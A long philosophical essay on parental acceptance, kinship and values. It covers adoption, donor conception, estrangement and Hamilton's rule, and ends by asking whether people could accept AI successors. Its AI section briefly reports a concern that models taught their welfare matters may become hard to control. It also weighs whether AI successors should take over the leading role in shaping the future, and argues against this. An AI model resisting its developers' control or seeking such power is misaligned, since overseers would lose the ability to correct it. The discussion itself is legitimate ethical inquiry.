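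If a parent's love was never based on the child's worthiness, no change in the child's values can make the child unworthy of it. Frankfurt imagines that his children turn out "ferociously wicked" and that loving them threatens his own hope of leading a decent life. He might then find his love for them regrettable, but he suspects he would love them anyway.

Many parents would recognise themselves in this view, but it offers a strange account of what justifies their love. Frankfurt thinks love gives people reasons but does not itself need any. When Joan is in trouble, Teresa has a reason to help because she loves her. If Teresa had never loved Joan, she would have lacked this reason, and Frankfurt could not say that she had overlooked anything in her daughter that called for love. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on love makes a general version of this complaint against the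 idea that love confers value on people. If love does confer value, it is hard to make sense of people loving for better or worse reasons.

Velleman (1999), in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, thinks an unloving mother would be failing to see that her daughter is a person. He follows Kant in taking a person to be a being who can care about things reflectively and act for reasons. He thinks we must at least respect everyone who has this capacity, and that love is an optional further response to it, in which we lower our defences and let someone affect us.

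Velleman uses Kant's distinction between price and dignity to answer the objection that Teresa has no more reason to love Joan than to love anyone else, since everyone is a person. If something has a price, something else of equal worth can replace it. People have dignity, which means that the right way to appreciate them is to attend to each one without comparing them. Two people can therefore be equal in dignity without either being a substitute for the other. We love only a few people because we have limited attention and can't see into everyone equally well. Joan's walk and her jokes reveal a person to Teresa in a way that a stranger's do not.

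Velleman's view explains how Teresa can accept Joan without endorsing her values. Teresa responds to Joan's capacity to value things, which Joan was using when she thought about her faith at twenty-two and found that she no longer believed. Teresa can love that part of Joan and still believe Joan reached the wrong conclusion.

The encyclopedia objects that Velleman explains but doesn't justify our loving some people and not others. It quotes Neil Delaney's remark about romantic love that you want your lover to go on loving you if you become a schmuck, but also want a lover who would never love a schmuck. Velleman can account for the first wish much more easily than the second. This is less of a problem for parental love, since few children want a mother whose love is that discerning.

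### Children nobody would have chosen

Michael Sandel's *The Case against Perfection* (2007), which opposes genetic enhancement, describes an attitude that parents can take before they know anything about their child. Sandel calls it "openness to the unbidden", a phrase he borrows from the theologian William F. May. He argues that we choose our friends and spouses partly for qualities we find attractive, but we don't choose our children, and parents who try to design a child want to master something they should receive as a gift. He also agrees with May that parents need both an accepting love, which affirms the child as she is, and a transforming love, which seeks her good, and that each corrects the excesses of the other.

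Teresa showed both kinds of love. She taught Joan to pray, and she kept phoning her after Joan stopped praying. But Sandel is mainly concerned with talents and bodily traits, and values are a harder case. A father who treated his son's cruelty as an unbidden gift would be failing the boy. Openness to the unbidden is a good reason to welcome a child without conditions, but it doesn't justify indifference to what the child becomes.

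For *Far from the Tree* (2012), Andrew Solomon interviewed more than three hundred families with children who were profoundly unlike their parents. They included deaf children of hearing parents, dwarfs, prodigies, transgender children, children with schizophrenia, children conceived in rape, and children who had committed serious crimes. Solomon uses "vertical identities" for traits that usually pass from parent to child, such as language, and "horizontal identities" for traits that a child shares with peers instead of parents. Many of the parents told him they were grateful for experiences they would once have done anything to avoid.

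Most of these differences are not in values, but some of the crimes come closer. Solomon spent many hours with Tom and Sue Klebold. In 1999, their son Dylan and another student shot dead twelve students and a teacher at Columbine High School in Colorado, then killed themselves. Sue Klebold told Solomon that she was glad to have had the children she did. She said she knew it would have been better for the world if Dylan had never been born, but she believed it would not have been better for her.

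Her answer supports the hypothesis that values never mattered, since she was still glad to have had Dylan after he did something monstrous, much as Frankfurt predicted of himself. But she had known him for seventeen years as a boy who seemed gentle, and she came to think he had been severely depressed. Her love may have depended partly on believing that the murders did not show what he was really like. The parents who agreed to talk to Solomon were also probably more at peace with their children than those who refused.

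### Why the reasons do not reach outsiders

Sue Klebold distinguished between what was good for her and what was good for the world. The parents of the students her son Dylan killed could understand her love for him, and some might have been moved by it, but it gave them no reason to be glad that he had lived. Her reason was agent-relative, meaning that it depended on her own relationship to him. Even if every parent has such a reason to be glad of their own child, it does not follow that anyone has one to be glad of other people's children.

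Velleman doubts that love by itself gives even the parent a reason to favour the child. He finds the idea of showing love for one's own children by having less compassion for others bizarre, since his sympathy for his children's difficulties at school naturally extends to their classmates. He agrees that a man should save his drowning wife before a stranger, but he thinks the stranger is worth just as much and that the man's reasons lie in the couple's commitments to each other, their mutual dependence and their shared past.

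Partiality can also leave people outside the relationship worse off. Lange illustrates this with a society of three people. When two of them become close, the third loses help they might otherwise have given him, and comes last whenever they can't help everyone. One reply is that the two friends may owe each other more without owing him any less. Even if that is right, their friendship gives him no reason to love either of them.

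In *Legitimate Parental Partiality*, Brighouse and Swift think that parents may read their children bedtime stories but may not buy them places at elite private schools, although either can give a child an advantage over others. They think the distinctive goods that families provide justify parents' partiality, and reading together at bedtime contributes to those goods far more directly than paying school fees does. It is harder still to see how family life could require a mayor to make his daughter the next mayor, and the office, unlike his watch, isn't his to leave to her.

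### Children not yet conceived

Even a parent's reasons may be weaker before the child exists. Douglas imagines a couple who are going to have a child but have not yet conceived. They win £10,000 and put it aside for the child's education instead of giving it to a charity that helps educate poor children in Africa. He thinks common sense allows this as readily as it allows parents to favour a child they already have. But he argues that the usual justifications for partiality give the couple weaker reasons than they give existing parents.

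Some of these justifications depend on a kind of relationship that the couple do not yet have. They have not agreed to support a child or begun to create one. They probably can't love their future child yet either, because love attaches to a particular individual. Douglas supports this with the case of another couple, who are about to have fertility treatment. A phone call makes the man fifteen minutes late in giving his sperm sample, so a different sperm fertilises the egg and they have a different child. This couple would not feel that they had lost anyone, so they were presumably not attached to the child they would otherwise have had.

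Perhaps the couple with the lottery money should save it to meet their future obligations to their child. Douglas replies that parents owe their children special consideration as well as benefits. He describes Edith, who tries to give her own child no more priority than any other child in need. She rarely meets other children in need, so she spends as much on her child as her neighbour Femke, who puts her own child first in the normal way. Even so, something is wrong with the way Edith treats her child. If the problem is a lack of special consideration, the couple could give all their winnings to charity and still give their child special consideration once it was born.

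Other justifications appeal to something good that partiality will bring about, such as love or the success of a project. These can apply before a child exists, but they are likely to be weaker then. Someone who has written one page of a novel loses much less by abandoning it than someone with one chapter left to write, and the couple are in a similar position to the first writer. Genes and family membership already connect them to their future child, but Douglas does not think these connections alone could explain the strong reasons parents have. He concludes that either our reasons to favour future children are weaker, or philosophers have not yet found all the reasons parents have.

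Douglas's couple can expect to meet their child, but Teresa will never meet anyone alive in 2200. She will therefore never have a parent's reasons to be glad of them, and can't save now to act on such reasons later. Unless genes, culture or membership of the same species give her a special reason, she has only the reasons anyone has to be glad of them, such as that their lives go well and that they treat others decently. Their values directly affect these things, so it is reasonable for her to care more about the values of distant descendants than her acceptance of Joan might suggest.

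### Duties to AI systems

Lange lists relationships with artificial intelligence among the topics that philosophers of partiality have only begun to study, and existing accounts differ about them. Frankfurt thinks people can love countries and ideals, so presumably someone could love an AI system, which would then be precious to that person whatever it was like. For Velleman, loving a system as a person would be appropriate only if it could really care about things and reflect on what it cared about, though it would not have to care about the same things we do.

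How Brewer-Davis's account applies would depend on how far people and the system shaped each other. She imagines repeated visits to someone who, because of brain damage, never remembers the visitor. The visits may be worth making, but they can't form a relationship with a value of its own. The same would apply to a system that kept nothing from one conversation to the next, though not necessarily to one that changed through years of contact with the same person. She also discusses a school bully who deeply affects a victim but is hardly affected by them, and so has most of the responsibility. By the same reasoning, a company that forms a system's values could have responsibilities towards the system even if the system has little effect on the company, provided that the system has a mind to shape.

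Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that people would owe some AI systems more than they owe human strangers. They mean human-grade AI, which can reason much as people do and can feel joy and suffering. They did not think anyone had built such a system yet. Their argument begins with the principle that if one being deserves less moral consideration than another, some relevant difference between the two must explain why. They hold that only psychological and social differences are directly relevant, so whether a being is made of silicon or flesh does not matter in itself. Since an AI could in principle be like us in every relevant respect, it could deserve as much consideration as we do.

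Schwitzgebel and Garza reject the argument that an AI could not complain if its makers ended its existence, because it owes that existence to them. They imagine a human-grade robot that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After a couple of years, its owner decides to end it and spend the $10 on a magazine subscription instead, and tells the robot to be thankful for the time it has had. They compare this with a couple who decide on their son's ninth birthday that they would rather buy a boat, and kill him painlessly. The boy's happiness would not excuse the killing, and neither would the fact that the couple would never have had him if they had known they would have to support him until he was eighteen.

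They conclude that creating someone increases what you owe them. The makers of a human-grade AI would have chosen to bring it into existence, and might also have chosen how happy it would normally be, so they would be responsible for its welfare in a way they are not for a stranger's. Their relationship to the AI would be most like that of a parent to a child or, if they controlled its whole world, a god to its creatures.

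This is an argument for a duty of care, not for handing over power. Parents owe the most care to newborn babies, who have no power at all. Children do grow up, and parents who kept a healthy adult daughter locked in the house would wrong her. Schwitzgebel and Garza think makers should support an AI or at least send it out with a fair chance of a satisfactory life, which would presumably involve some independence. But when Joan turned eighteen, she gained control of her own life and one vote, not control of her parents' lives or votes. An AI successor would take over the leading role in shaping everyone's future, and parents do not owe their children anything like that.

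Even giving each AI one vote might be too much. Schwitzgebel and Garza describe an AI that divides into a million human-grade AIs on 1 November. They all vote for their favourite candidate on 2 November and merge again on 3 November. Each of them may deserve as much consideration as a human voter, but counting their votes equally would let an AI that was recently a single being decide the election.

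A maker's additional duty is also agent-relative. A company that created a system that could suffer would owe it more than people who had no part in making it would. Schwitzgebel and Garza add that citizens share responsibility for harm when they knowingly or negligently accept policies that allow people to mistreat AI systems. That would be a reason to change the policies, but not to put the systems in charge.

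AI companies already disagree about whether to protect their models. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that from 12 November it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them (Business Standard, *Can AI 'feel' pain? Anthropic bans 'cruel' behaviour towards its models*). The ban covers only extreme cases, and the company has said it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. He later called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because he thinks models will be very hard to control if they are taught that their welfare matters (TechSpot, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, December 2026). If he is right, caring for AI systems without losing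 power over them may be difficult in practice. But his argument is about what developers teach their models, whereas a ban on cruelty restricts users and gives the models no additional power.

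## Genetic kinship, tested by adoption, step-families and chosen kin

Genetic relatedness fades quickly over the generations, and many parents are glad of children who inherited none of their genes. Both facts count against the view that people accept their descendants because of shared blood. Many people would say that Teresa already has a tie to people alive in 2200, whom she will never meet, because some of them may be descended from her, and that blood is also why she could never wish Joan away. If they are right, AI successors lack the basis for this acceptance, since they inherit nobody's genes.

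### Hamilton's rule

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative at a cost to oneself. His condition, known as Hamilton's rule, is *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* is the benefit to the relative, both measured in offspring. Relatedness, *r*, is the share of genes that the two have in common through recent ancestors. It excludes other genetic similarity because any two people have nearly all their DNA in common.

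A hypothetical gene that disposes people to help their relatives shows why the rule holds. Each time a carrier helps, she has *c* fewer children and her relative has *b* more. The relative's extra children add copies of the gene only if the relative carries it too, which has probability *r*. On average, the gene gains copies in proportion to *rb* and loses them in proportion to *c*, so it becomes more common if *rb* is greater than *c*.

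A mother passes half of her genes to each child, so *r* is 1/2 for a child and 1/4 for a grandchild. Suppose a sacrifice would leave Teresa with one fewer child and allow a relative to have three more. If the relative is Joan, *rb* is 1/2 × 3, or 1.5, which is more than the one child Teresa forgoes, so selection favours the sacrifice. If the relative is Peter, *rb* is 0.75, and selection does not favour it.

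By the tenth generation, *r* has halved ten times, to 1/1,024. Selection would favour a sacrifice by Teresa for that descendant only if the descendant gained more than a thousand times what she lost. The descendant's family tree has 1,024 places at Teresa's level, so about a thousand other people are as closely related to the descendant as she is, unless marriages between cousins put some of them in more than one place. Because DNA passes down in long pieces, the descendant may well have inherited none of Teresa's. If a parent's gladness should be in proportion to relatedness, Teresa has 512 times as much reason to be glad of Joan as of this descendant.

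The rule contains no term for values. Joan's relatedness to her mother is still 1/2, as it was when they went to Mass together. Values can matter only indirectly, for instance by changing how many children someone has. If Joan had kept her mother's faith and become a nun, helping her would have brought Teresa no grandchildren, so selection would not have favoured that help, even though they shared a faith. Kinship would therefore explain why Joan's unbelief did not end her mother's acceptance.

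It would not show that Teresa is right to be glad of Joan. Natural selection may also have disposed people to distrust strangers, but that does not settle whether they should. Teresa does not help Joan in order to spread her genes, either. Golombok, Jones and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Third-Party Assisted Reproduction* that the evolutionary reason parents came to care for their children is different from what prompts a particular parent to do so, such as a baby's crying or a physical resemblance. An unrelated baby's crying can also prompt care, so Hamilton's rule is compatible with wholehearted love for an adopted child, even though *r* is roughly zero.

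### Adoptive parents and step-parents

The rule still predicts that parents will do more for children who are more closely related to them, if the sacrifice and the benefit are the same for each child.

The sociologists Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007), in *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents*, used a national survey of American children in kindergarten and first grade to compare families headed by two adoptive parents to other kinds of family. The adoptive parents invested the most in their children, partly because they were better off. After allowing for that, they invested about as much as couples raising their biological children.

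This does not prove that genes make no difference. Adoption agencies check applicants' homes, health and finances, but nobody checks couples who conceive naturally. People who suspect they could not love an unrelated child probably don't apply. Adoptive parents may also spend more because their children need more help. Segal (2015) avoided some of these problems by comparing adopted and biological children in the same family. The adopted children were rated higher on unfavourable traits, but not differently on favourable ones. This could reflect a bias against adopted children or a real difference in behaviour.

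Adopted children have more psychological problems on average. According to the research that Golombok and colleagues review, the difference is small and comes from severe difficulties in a minority of children. It has more to do with experiences before adoption, such as neglect, a succession of carers, or exposure to drugs and alcohol in the womb, than with the lack of a genetic link. Rulli (2014), in *Preferring a Genetically-Related Child*, cites a review of 39 studies in which children who joined their adoptive families before their first birthday were as securely attached as other children.

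Stepchildren have fared worse. *Adoption Does Not Increase the Risk of Mortality among Taiwanese Girls* describes a famous series of studies, mostly by the psychologists Martin Daly and Margo Wilson, which found that stepchildren were more likely than biological children to be abused, neglected or murdered. In British data, Daly and Wilson found that stepfathers killed young children at more than a hundred times the rate of genetic fathers. *Child Homicides by Stepfathers* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Russell Jonsson, 2019) repeated the analysis with newer figures and put the ratio at about sixteen. For stepfathers living with the mother, the ratio was about six after adjusting for the men's ages. Such killings are very rare, even among stepfathers.

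Milder differences are more common. Golombok and colleagues describe research in which parents with both stepchildren and biological children were less affectionate towards their stepchildren. But step-families also tend to have less money and less support, and their mothers are more often depressed. Many stepchildren have recently lost daily contact with a parent they loved, and some are hostile to the step-parent, who may be less affectionate in response.

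Adopted children and stepchildren are equally unrelated to the adults who raise them. If being unrelated were enough to put stepchildren in danger, adopted children should be in similar danger, but the Taiwanese research found that adoption did not increase girls' risk of dying. One likely explanation is that an adoptive mother sets out to have a child, while a stepfather usually sets out to live with the child's mother. Golombok (2021), in *Love and Truth*, notes that step-parents generally do not see their stepchildren as their own.

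Genes probably still have some influence. The Taiwanese paper mentions studies in which American fathers and Xhosa fathers in South Africa invested more in their genetic children, but also an American sample in which foster children did about as well with strangers as with relatives. *Predictors of Grandparental Investment Decisions in Contemporary Europe* found that biological grandparents were more likely to invest heavily in a grandchild, after allowing for other factors. It adds that people may help relatives partly because they expect help in return. These are differences in how much people do for a child, and a grandfather who does less for a step-grandson may still be glad the boy exists.

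### Children from donated eggs and sperm

Families formed with donated eggs or sperm provide a cleaner test, because the parents raise the child from birth, with no earlier mistreatment or abandonment. Susan Golombok's British study, which began around 2000, compared 80 families who had conceived without help with 51 who had used a donated egg, 50 who had used donated sperm and 42 who had used a surrogate. Egg donation leaves the mother with no genetic link to the child she gives birth to, and sperm donation leaves the father without one.

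Golombok reports that mothers who had used donated eggs or sperm at first responded more positively to their children than mothers who had conceived without help, though many people had expected these parents to be distant or hostile. The mothers who had used donors showed more warmth and enjoyed parenthood more when their children were one, and took more pleasure in them at two.

Later results were more mixed. At seven, children from sperm donation were more negative towards their fathers during a shared task, though the fathers were as warm as other fathers. Only 28% of sperm-donation parents had told their children about the donor by then, and secrecy may have caused some of the strain. *A Longitudinal Study of Families Formed Through Reproductive Donation* (Golombok, Ilioi and colleagues, 2017) compared 87 families who had used donors or surrogates with 54 who had not, when the children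 were fourteen. Mothers who had used donated eggs were less accepting of their teenagers than mothers who had used donated sperm, and their families got on less well.

Most of the differences had gone by the time the children were twenty. Golombok and colleagues compared 65 donor and surrogacy families with 52 others and found no reliable difference in the mothers' mental health, the young adults' adjustment or the quality of the mothers' relationships with them. The kind of family accounted for about 2% of the variation in the mothers' warmth and responsiveness and about 7% of the variation in conflict, and both figures could easily have arisen by chance. The young adults felt about equally accepted by their mothers across the groups. However, mothers who had used donated eggs reported more problems in their family relationships than those who had used donated sperm.

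A study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. It could reliably detect a gap of half a standard deviation or more between the donor and surrogacy families and the rest, but only a much larger gap between egg donation and sperm donation. Dropout made this worse, since 17 of the 51 egg-donation families remained after twenty years, compared with 52 of the 80 families who had conceived without help. Among families who took part at fourteen, those who later left did not look noticeably less happy than those who stayed. But the egg-donation group, which matters most for testing the role of the mother's genes, was also the smallest.

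The parents had also badly wanted a child, often going through years of treatment. When the University of Cambridge announced the results, Golombok remarked that "really wanting children seems to trump everything". If so, their commitment may have made up for a disadvantage that the lack of a genetic tie would otherwise have caused.

*A Longitudinal Study of Families Created Using Egg Donation* (Imrie, Lysons and colleagues, 2023) compared two groups of parents who had all needed fertility treatment. In 72 families the parents had used a donated egg, and in 50 they had used in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body. When the children were five, mothers in the two groups interacted with them equally well. But the egg-donation mothers were more stressed and less confident as parents. They also reported more anger towards their children and thought their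 children were less happy.

These results suggest that the genetic tie makes some difference to how secure a mother feels, even when she raises the child equally well, but they don't suggest that lacking it stops her being glad of the child. Some of the women in an earlier phase had worried during pregnancy that they would not bond with the baby, but by its first birthday most felt it was theirs.

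### Chosen kin

Some people make families without marriage or birth. In *Families We Choose* (1991), the anthropologist Kath Weston described gay men and lesbians in the San Francisco Bay Area who counted friends, lovers and former lovers as family. Some had lost their relatives' support when they came out, and others feared they would. Their chosen kin did much of what relatives usually do, such as sharing holidays and caring for one another when sick.

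The people Weston described had reason to doubt that shared genes guarantee a lasting family tie, because parents who put a son out of the house are still as closely related to him as before. The friends who took such men in show that a lasting tie can also form without shared genes.

But chosen kin are weaker evidence about descendants than adopted children are. They are mostly adults of about the same age who can get to know each other before deciding to become family. Many share values or experiences, and people can drop a friend whose values they come to despise. Teresa did not choose Joan in this way, nor did she choose for Joan to be an atheist.

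Lesbian couples who have children provide a closer comparison, since usually only one of the mothers has a genetic tie to the child. In *Relationships between mothers and children in families formed by shared biological motherhood*, Golombok, Shaw and colleagues (2023) compared these couples with couples in which one woman gave birth to a child from her partner's egg, giving both a biological tie. Mothers in both groups had bonded strongly with their children and felt positive about the relationship. Earlier research had found that some women felt unequal when only their partner was the biological mother, so the tie can matter to people even when they love the child without it.

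### Eight reasons for wanting a genetic child

Many people who agree that adoptive parents love their children would still rather have a genetic child. Rulli asks how good their reasons are. She imagines someone who has just decided to become a parent when the local fire station takes in an abandoned newborn. The baby needs a family, and adoption would be quick and cheap. Rulli assumes people in this position have a duty to adopt unless something important outweighs it, then considers eight reasons for having a genetic child instead.

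| Reason | Rulli's reply |
|---|---|
| To have a child who looks like me | This is too trivial to outweigh a baby's need for parents |
| To have a family resemblance | People value this as a sign of the genetic tie, so it cannot explain why the tie is valuable |
| To have a child with a similar mind | Genes only improve the odds, and good parents do not depend on this for their happiness |
| To express a couple's love | What is most valuable in their love is their shared values and commitments, and an adopted child can grow up with these |
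| To live on after death | Genes halve with every generation, and adopted children can inherit customs and beliefs |
| To have the genetic tie for its own sake | It cannot matter enough if it gives parents no reason to favour a genetic child over an adopted one |
| To create a person | This has no value unless someone also raises the child, and adopters do that too |
| To experience pregnancy | This may be a good enough reason for some women, though only for one child |

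Rulli's discussion of similar minds also applies to Teresa and Joan. She imagines two musicians who look forward to recitals and a family ensemble, but whose genetic child has no musical talent. If having a musical child was central to their lives, they will be disappointed in the child, and the child may notice. She thinks good parents must be able to find satisfaction in the many ways their children might turn out. A wish they can give up this easily is not important enough to outweigh the baby's need.

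Faith is harder to treat this way than music. Rulli allows parents to be distressed when a child falls ill, because illness is bad for the child, and Teresa thinks unbelief is bad for Joan. Teresa could therefore be sad for Joan's sake without being disappointed in her. But a genetic tie does little to protect parents from this sadness. An adopted daughter might well have kept Teresa's religion, and if Teresa wanted above all to pass on her faith, a daughter who did would have done more for her immortality than Joan has.

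The hardest reason to assess is that people may value the genetic tie for its own sake. Kolodny, who otherwise stresses shared history, tentatively suggests a basis for this. A continuous biological process is part of what connects me to my future self and gives me a reason to care about that person. My genetic child also grew out of a biological process that began in me or my partner, so perhaps I have a similar reason to care about the child. Rulli finds some support for this in a case where a hospital sends two newborns home with the wrong parents. Even if both couples would be excellent parents, most people think each couple may prefer their genetic child.

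Rulli replies with the case of a family that has one genetic child and one adopted child. Almost everyone thinks it would be wrong for the parents to give their genetic child better presents or more help. If the genetic tie can't justify treating the two differently, she argues, it makes too little difference to family life to outweigh an orphan's need for parents.

This argument is more convincing about how parents should treat their children than about what they should feel. A mother may have a duty to treat her genetic and adopted children equally and still take particular pleasure in seeing her own late mother's smile on one child's face. That pleasure might be reasonable even though it would be wrong for her to act on it. It adds to her gladness that the child exists, but she can be just as glad of her adopted child for other reasons. Rulli's argument also concerns people who have not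 yet had a child, so it does not imply that Teresa, who already has Joan, is mistaken to value their genetic tie.

### Knowing one's biological relatives

Velleman (2015), in *Beyond Price*, thinks that biological ties matter a great deal, mainly to the child. His essay "Family History" describes a photograph in his living room of his great-grandparents, who left Ukraine for London and later moved to New York. His great-grandmother signed her children's birth certificates with an x. He knows that he has inherited some of their drive, but he can't tell whether it came through his upbringing or his genes.

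Velleman's argument begins with how people know what they are like. I can recognise a friend's face without being able to describe it, and Velleman thinks I know much of my own personality in the same way. Mirrors are little help because people pose in front of them. Parents and siblings help more, because in them I can see from the outside what someone like me is like and what such a person can make of a life. Velleman compares never meeting any biological relatives to living in a world without reflective surfaces.

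He points out that, on a conservative estimate, about half of adopted people look for their birth parents at some point. He concludes that it is wrong to conceive a child with sperm or eggs from an anonymous donor, because this deliberately creates someone who will lack half of that knowledge. He does not object to adoption, because an adopted child has already lost the biological parents and needs someone to take their place. He also does not think anyone should regret a particular donor-conceived child.

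Sally Haslanger, a philosopher with two adopted children, replies to Velleman in *Family, Ancestry and Self* (2009). She sees some value in contact with birth families, and she and her husband have worked hard to stay close to their children's. But she denies that depriving a child of such contact is wrong in itself. Velleman says that most people rely on their biological relatives to form an identity. Haslanger answers that at certain times most white Americans have relied on being white to form theirs, which doesn't make it a good way to form an identity.

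Haslanger also asks what it would mean for contact with biological relatives to be a basic good. If it means that nobody can have a minimally good life without such contact, many adopted people are counterexamples. If it means only that contact helps, then failing to provide it need not be wrong, just as it need not be wrong to keep your savings when giving them to a homeless person would help him. A third possibility is that people need contact for a good life, though not for a minimally good one. She thinks this depends on the society. Adam Smith observed that an eighteenth-century labourer would have been ashamed to go out without a linen shirt, though the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen. Similarly, adopted people may need to know their origins more in a society where people keep asking who their real parents are.

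A later defence of biological families, *All you need is [somebody's] love*, argues that people raised without one or both biological parents have more problems of many kinds, and cites this in support of Velleman. But many of these people lost a parent through family breakdown or were adopted after early hardship, which could explain much of the difference.

Velleman's essay is more about what children need than about why parents are glad of them, but he does mention that parents may understand a child better if they know the relatives the child takes after. He says he would not have wanted to raise his son without having known his own grandfather, whom the boy resembles. Something similar could help Teresa live with Joan's unbelief. If Joan's refusal to go to Mass sounded just like Teresa's father refusing to see a doctor, Teresa might find her daughter's stubbornness familiar and even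 lovable. That would make Joan easier to accept, but it would not explain why adoptive parents, who seldom have this help, accept their children too.

### Whether a bare genetic tie creates duties

In all these families, somebody raised the child, so testing whether genes matter on their own requires a genetic parent who has had nothing to do with the child. The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a man who donates sperm and signs away any legal responsibility for the children. Years later, a child conceived with his sperm needs a bone marrow transplant, and the mother asks him to help. McMahan thinks the man has some responsibility to help, partly because of the biological tie.

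Beverley and Beebe, in *Blood is Thick but Unique Ability is Thicker*, tested whether other people agree. Each of 240 Americans recruited online read one of eight stories about a four-year-old with leukaemia. Depending on the story, the person who could donate marrow was a sperm or egg donor, a biological parent raising the child, a parent raising the child without a genetic tie, or a stranger. Participants rated how strong a moral responsibility that person had to help, on a scale from 2 to 14.

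On average, participants agreed that a parent raising the child had a responsibility to donate, whether or not the parent was genetically related to the child. They neither agreed nor disagreed about sperm and egg donors, and their ratings of these donors did not differ significantly from their ratings of strangers. Across all the stories, raising the child added about 3.1 points to the rating and a biological tie added about 1.5.

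Beverley and Beebe suspected that even this smaller effect had another cause. People may think that a biological relative ought to help because a relative's tissue is more likely to match, so perhaps nobody else can help. In a second experiment, with 910 participants, they varied how many suitable donors the doctors knew about. Participants thought the sperm donor had a responsibility when he was the only suitable donor, or one of two or five, but not when he was one of thousands.

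The paper concludes that a biological tie probably creates no responsibility of its own, but its results do not fully support this. In the second experiment, the tie still raised ratings by about 1.3 points after controlling for the number of donors. When only one person could give bone marrow, participants also thought that a sperm donor had more responsibility than a stranger. They may have assumed that the sperm donor's marrow was a better match, but they may also have felt that he owed something to a child he had helped to create. The stranger also lived across the country, which could have made him seem less responsible.

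Even if the donor has a duty to help, it doesn't require him to feel glad. He could give his marrow, wish the child well and never think about the child again. His genetic relatedness to the child is 1/2, while Teresa's to her tenth-generation descendant would be 1/1,024, and they too would have no personal relationship. If the donor's much closer tie creates only a weak and disputed responsibility in a life-threatening emergency, Teresa's can hardly justify special gladness.

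### Genes, upbringing and AI successors

Parents can be wholeheartedly glad of a child who has none of their genes, so an AI successor's lack of human genes does not rule out accepting it. Genes also give people little reason to prefer their own remote descendants to machines, because those descendants are so distantly related to them. This removes one objection to Hanson's wider use of "descendant", which includes AI systems, but gives people no reason to be glad of such descendants. Parents without a genetic tie had other grounds for accepting their children, which an AI successor might not provide.

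Adopted and donor-conceived children grow up with people who feed them, teach them and adapt to them for many years. A developer that trains a model's values does something a little like this. But most people would have no part in forming an AI successor, so even if training counted as upbringing, the system would be like a child someone else had raised.

Adoptive parents commit themselves to a child for the child's own sake. People who build or buy AI systems usually want something the systems can do, so they are more like a stepfather who accepts a child because he wants to live with the mother. Someone could commit to an AI system for its own sake, but that would not commit anyone else. Adoption agencies check the adults because they will have power over the child. An AI successor would have more power than the people who took it in, so the people would need the protection.

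Third, the parents in these studies all had human children. An adoptive mother may know nothing about her baby's ancestry, but she knows that the baby will get hungry, learn to talk, want friends and one day grow old. A company could give an AI system a baby's face and cry, which might well set off parental feelings, but the system would not have a baby's needs or future. These families' experience therefore cannot show whether parental love would survive if the child were not human.

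## When differences over religion, sexuality and politics break families apart

Teresa went on phoning Joan after Joan left the Church, but some mothers in her position do not. The Conversation's *Why do some moms cut ties with their kids?*, by the family researcher Megan Gilligan, mentions a devout Catholic who became estranged from her son because she was upset that he had divorced and remarried. Estrangement is a lasting break or near-break in contact between family members. Cases like this are the main evidence against the hypothesis that values never mattered to acceptance. The woman was still her son's mother and they still shared a past, but this did not keep them in touch once they disagreed about marriage.

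### Estranged children and their siblings

In *Estrangement Between Mothers and Adult Children*, Gilligan, Suitor and Pillemer (2015) studied why a mother loses touch with one child and not with the others. Their data covered 2,013 adult children in 561 families and came from the mothers, who were typically in their late sixties or early seventies. They counted a child as estranged if mother and child had had no contact in the past year, or if they had very little contact and the mother said they weren't close. By this definition, 64 mothers were estranged from at least one child. Fewer than 2% of the mothers were estranged from more than one, so estranged children made up about 3 or 4% of all the children.

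Most of these children had brothers or sisters who were still in touch with the same mother, so the researchers could look for what set the estranged ones apart. They considered how far each child's values differed from the mother's, as she saw it, and whether the child had violated serious social norms, for example by committing crimes or abusing drugs. A difference in values strongly predicted estrangement, but violating social norms did not.

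The researchers had expected crime and addiction to do more damage. One possible explanation is that a son who steals to pay for drugs usually doesn't believe that stealing is right. He falls short of values he shares with his mother, and he may badly need her help. A daughter who thinks her mother's religion is false has rejected something her mother lives by, and may be doing very well without her. It is not always clear whether a child has rejected a value or failed to live up to it, since one of the mothers was upset by her son's dishonesty and another by her daughter's poor work ethic. *My Pride and Joy?*, a related paper about favourite and least favourite children, reports that mothers' disappointment also depended on their own values and expectations, rather than on whether a child had reached the usual milestones in education, work and marriage. If these mothers needed some agreement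 with a child to stay on good terms, it seems to have been about whatever mattered most to each of them.

This finding is weakened by its reliance on mothers' accounts of both the rift and their children's values, because a rift may itself make values look further apart. A mother who last spoke to her son during a quarrel about his marriage has little else to judge him by, and she may find it less painful to think that they never agreed than that he dislikes her. *Rifts between older mothers and their adult children usually endure* (Gilligan, 2022) reports that many of the estrangements had lasted for decades, so these mothers were describing their children's values long after the trouble began. They often said they were still upset about choices their children had made in early adulthood about marriage, education or work, which suggests that the disagreement came first, but a long silence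 can also affect memories. Researchers would have to ask about values before the break to establish which came first.

Even if the disagreements over values came before the estrangements, most mothers who disagree with a child stay in touch. About a third of American adults have moved away from their childhood religion, roughly ten times the share of children in these families who were estranged. So a large difference in values makes estrangement more likely, but still unlikely overall.

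### How long estrangement lasts

When Gilligan and her colleagues returned to the families seven years later, none of the mothers described a true reconciliation with an estranged child. Most of the mothers had since been through a major change, such as a serious illness or a husband's death. Some estranged children came home for their father's funeral, and a few mothers described being in the same room with them without speaking.

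In a national survey described in SciTechDaily's *A Startling Difference* (2023), Reczek, Stacey and Thomeer found much more change in whether parents and children were estranged. They used adult children's answers from 1994 to 2018 about 8,495 relationships with mothers and 8,119 with fathers. During that time, 6% of the children were estranged from their mothers at some point and 26% from their fathers. But 81% of the estrangements from mothers and 69% of those from fathers ended.

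The two results conflict less than they appear to. The children in the national survey were on average 26 when they first became estranged from their mothers and 23 from their fathers, so many of the breaks were new. The mothers in Gilligan's study were in their late seventies and eighties by the second interview, and the rifts they described had already lasted through many chances to mend. An estrangement could also be counted as over when a son began to phone more often, even if neither he nor his mother felt that they had made up.

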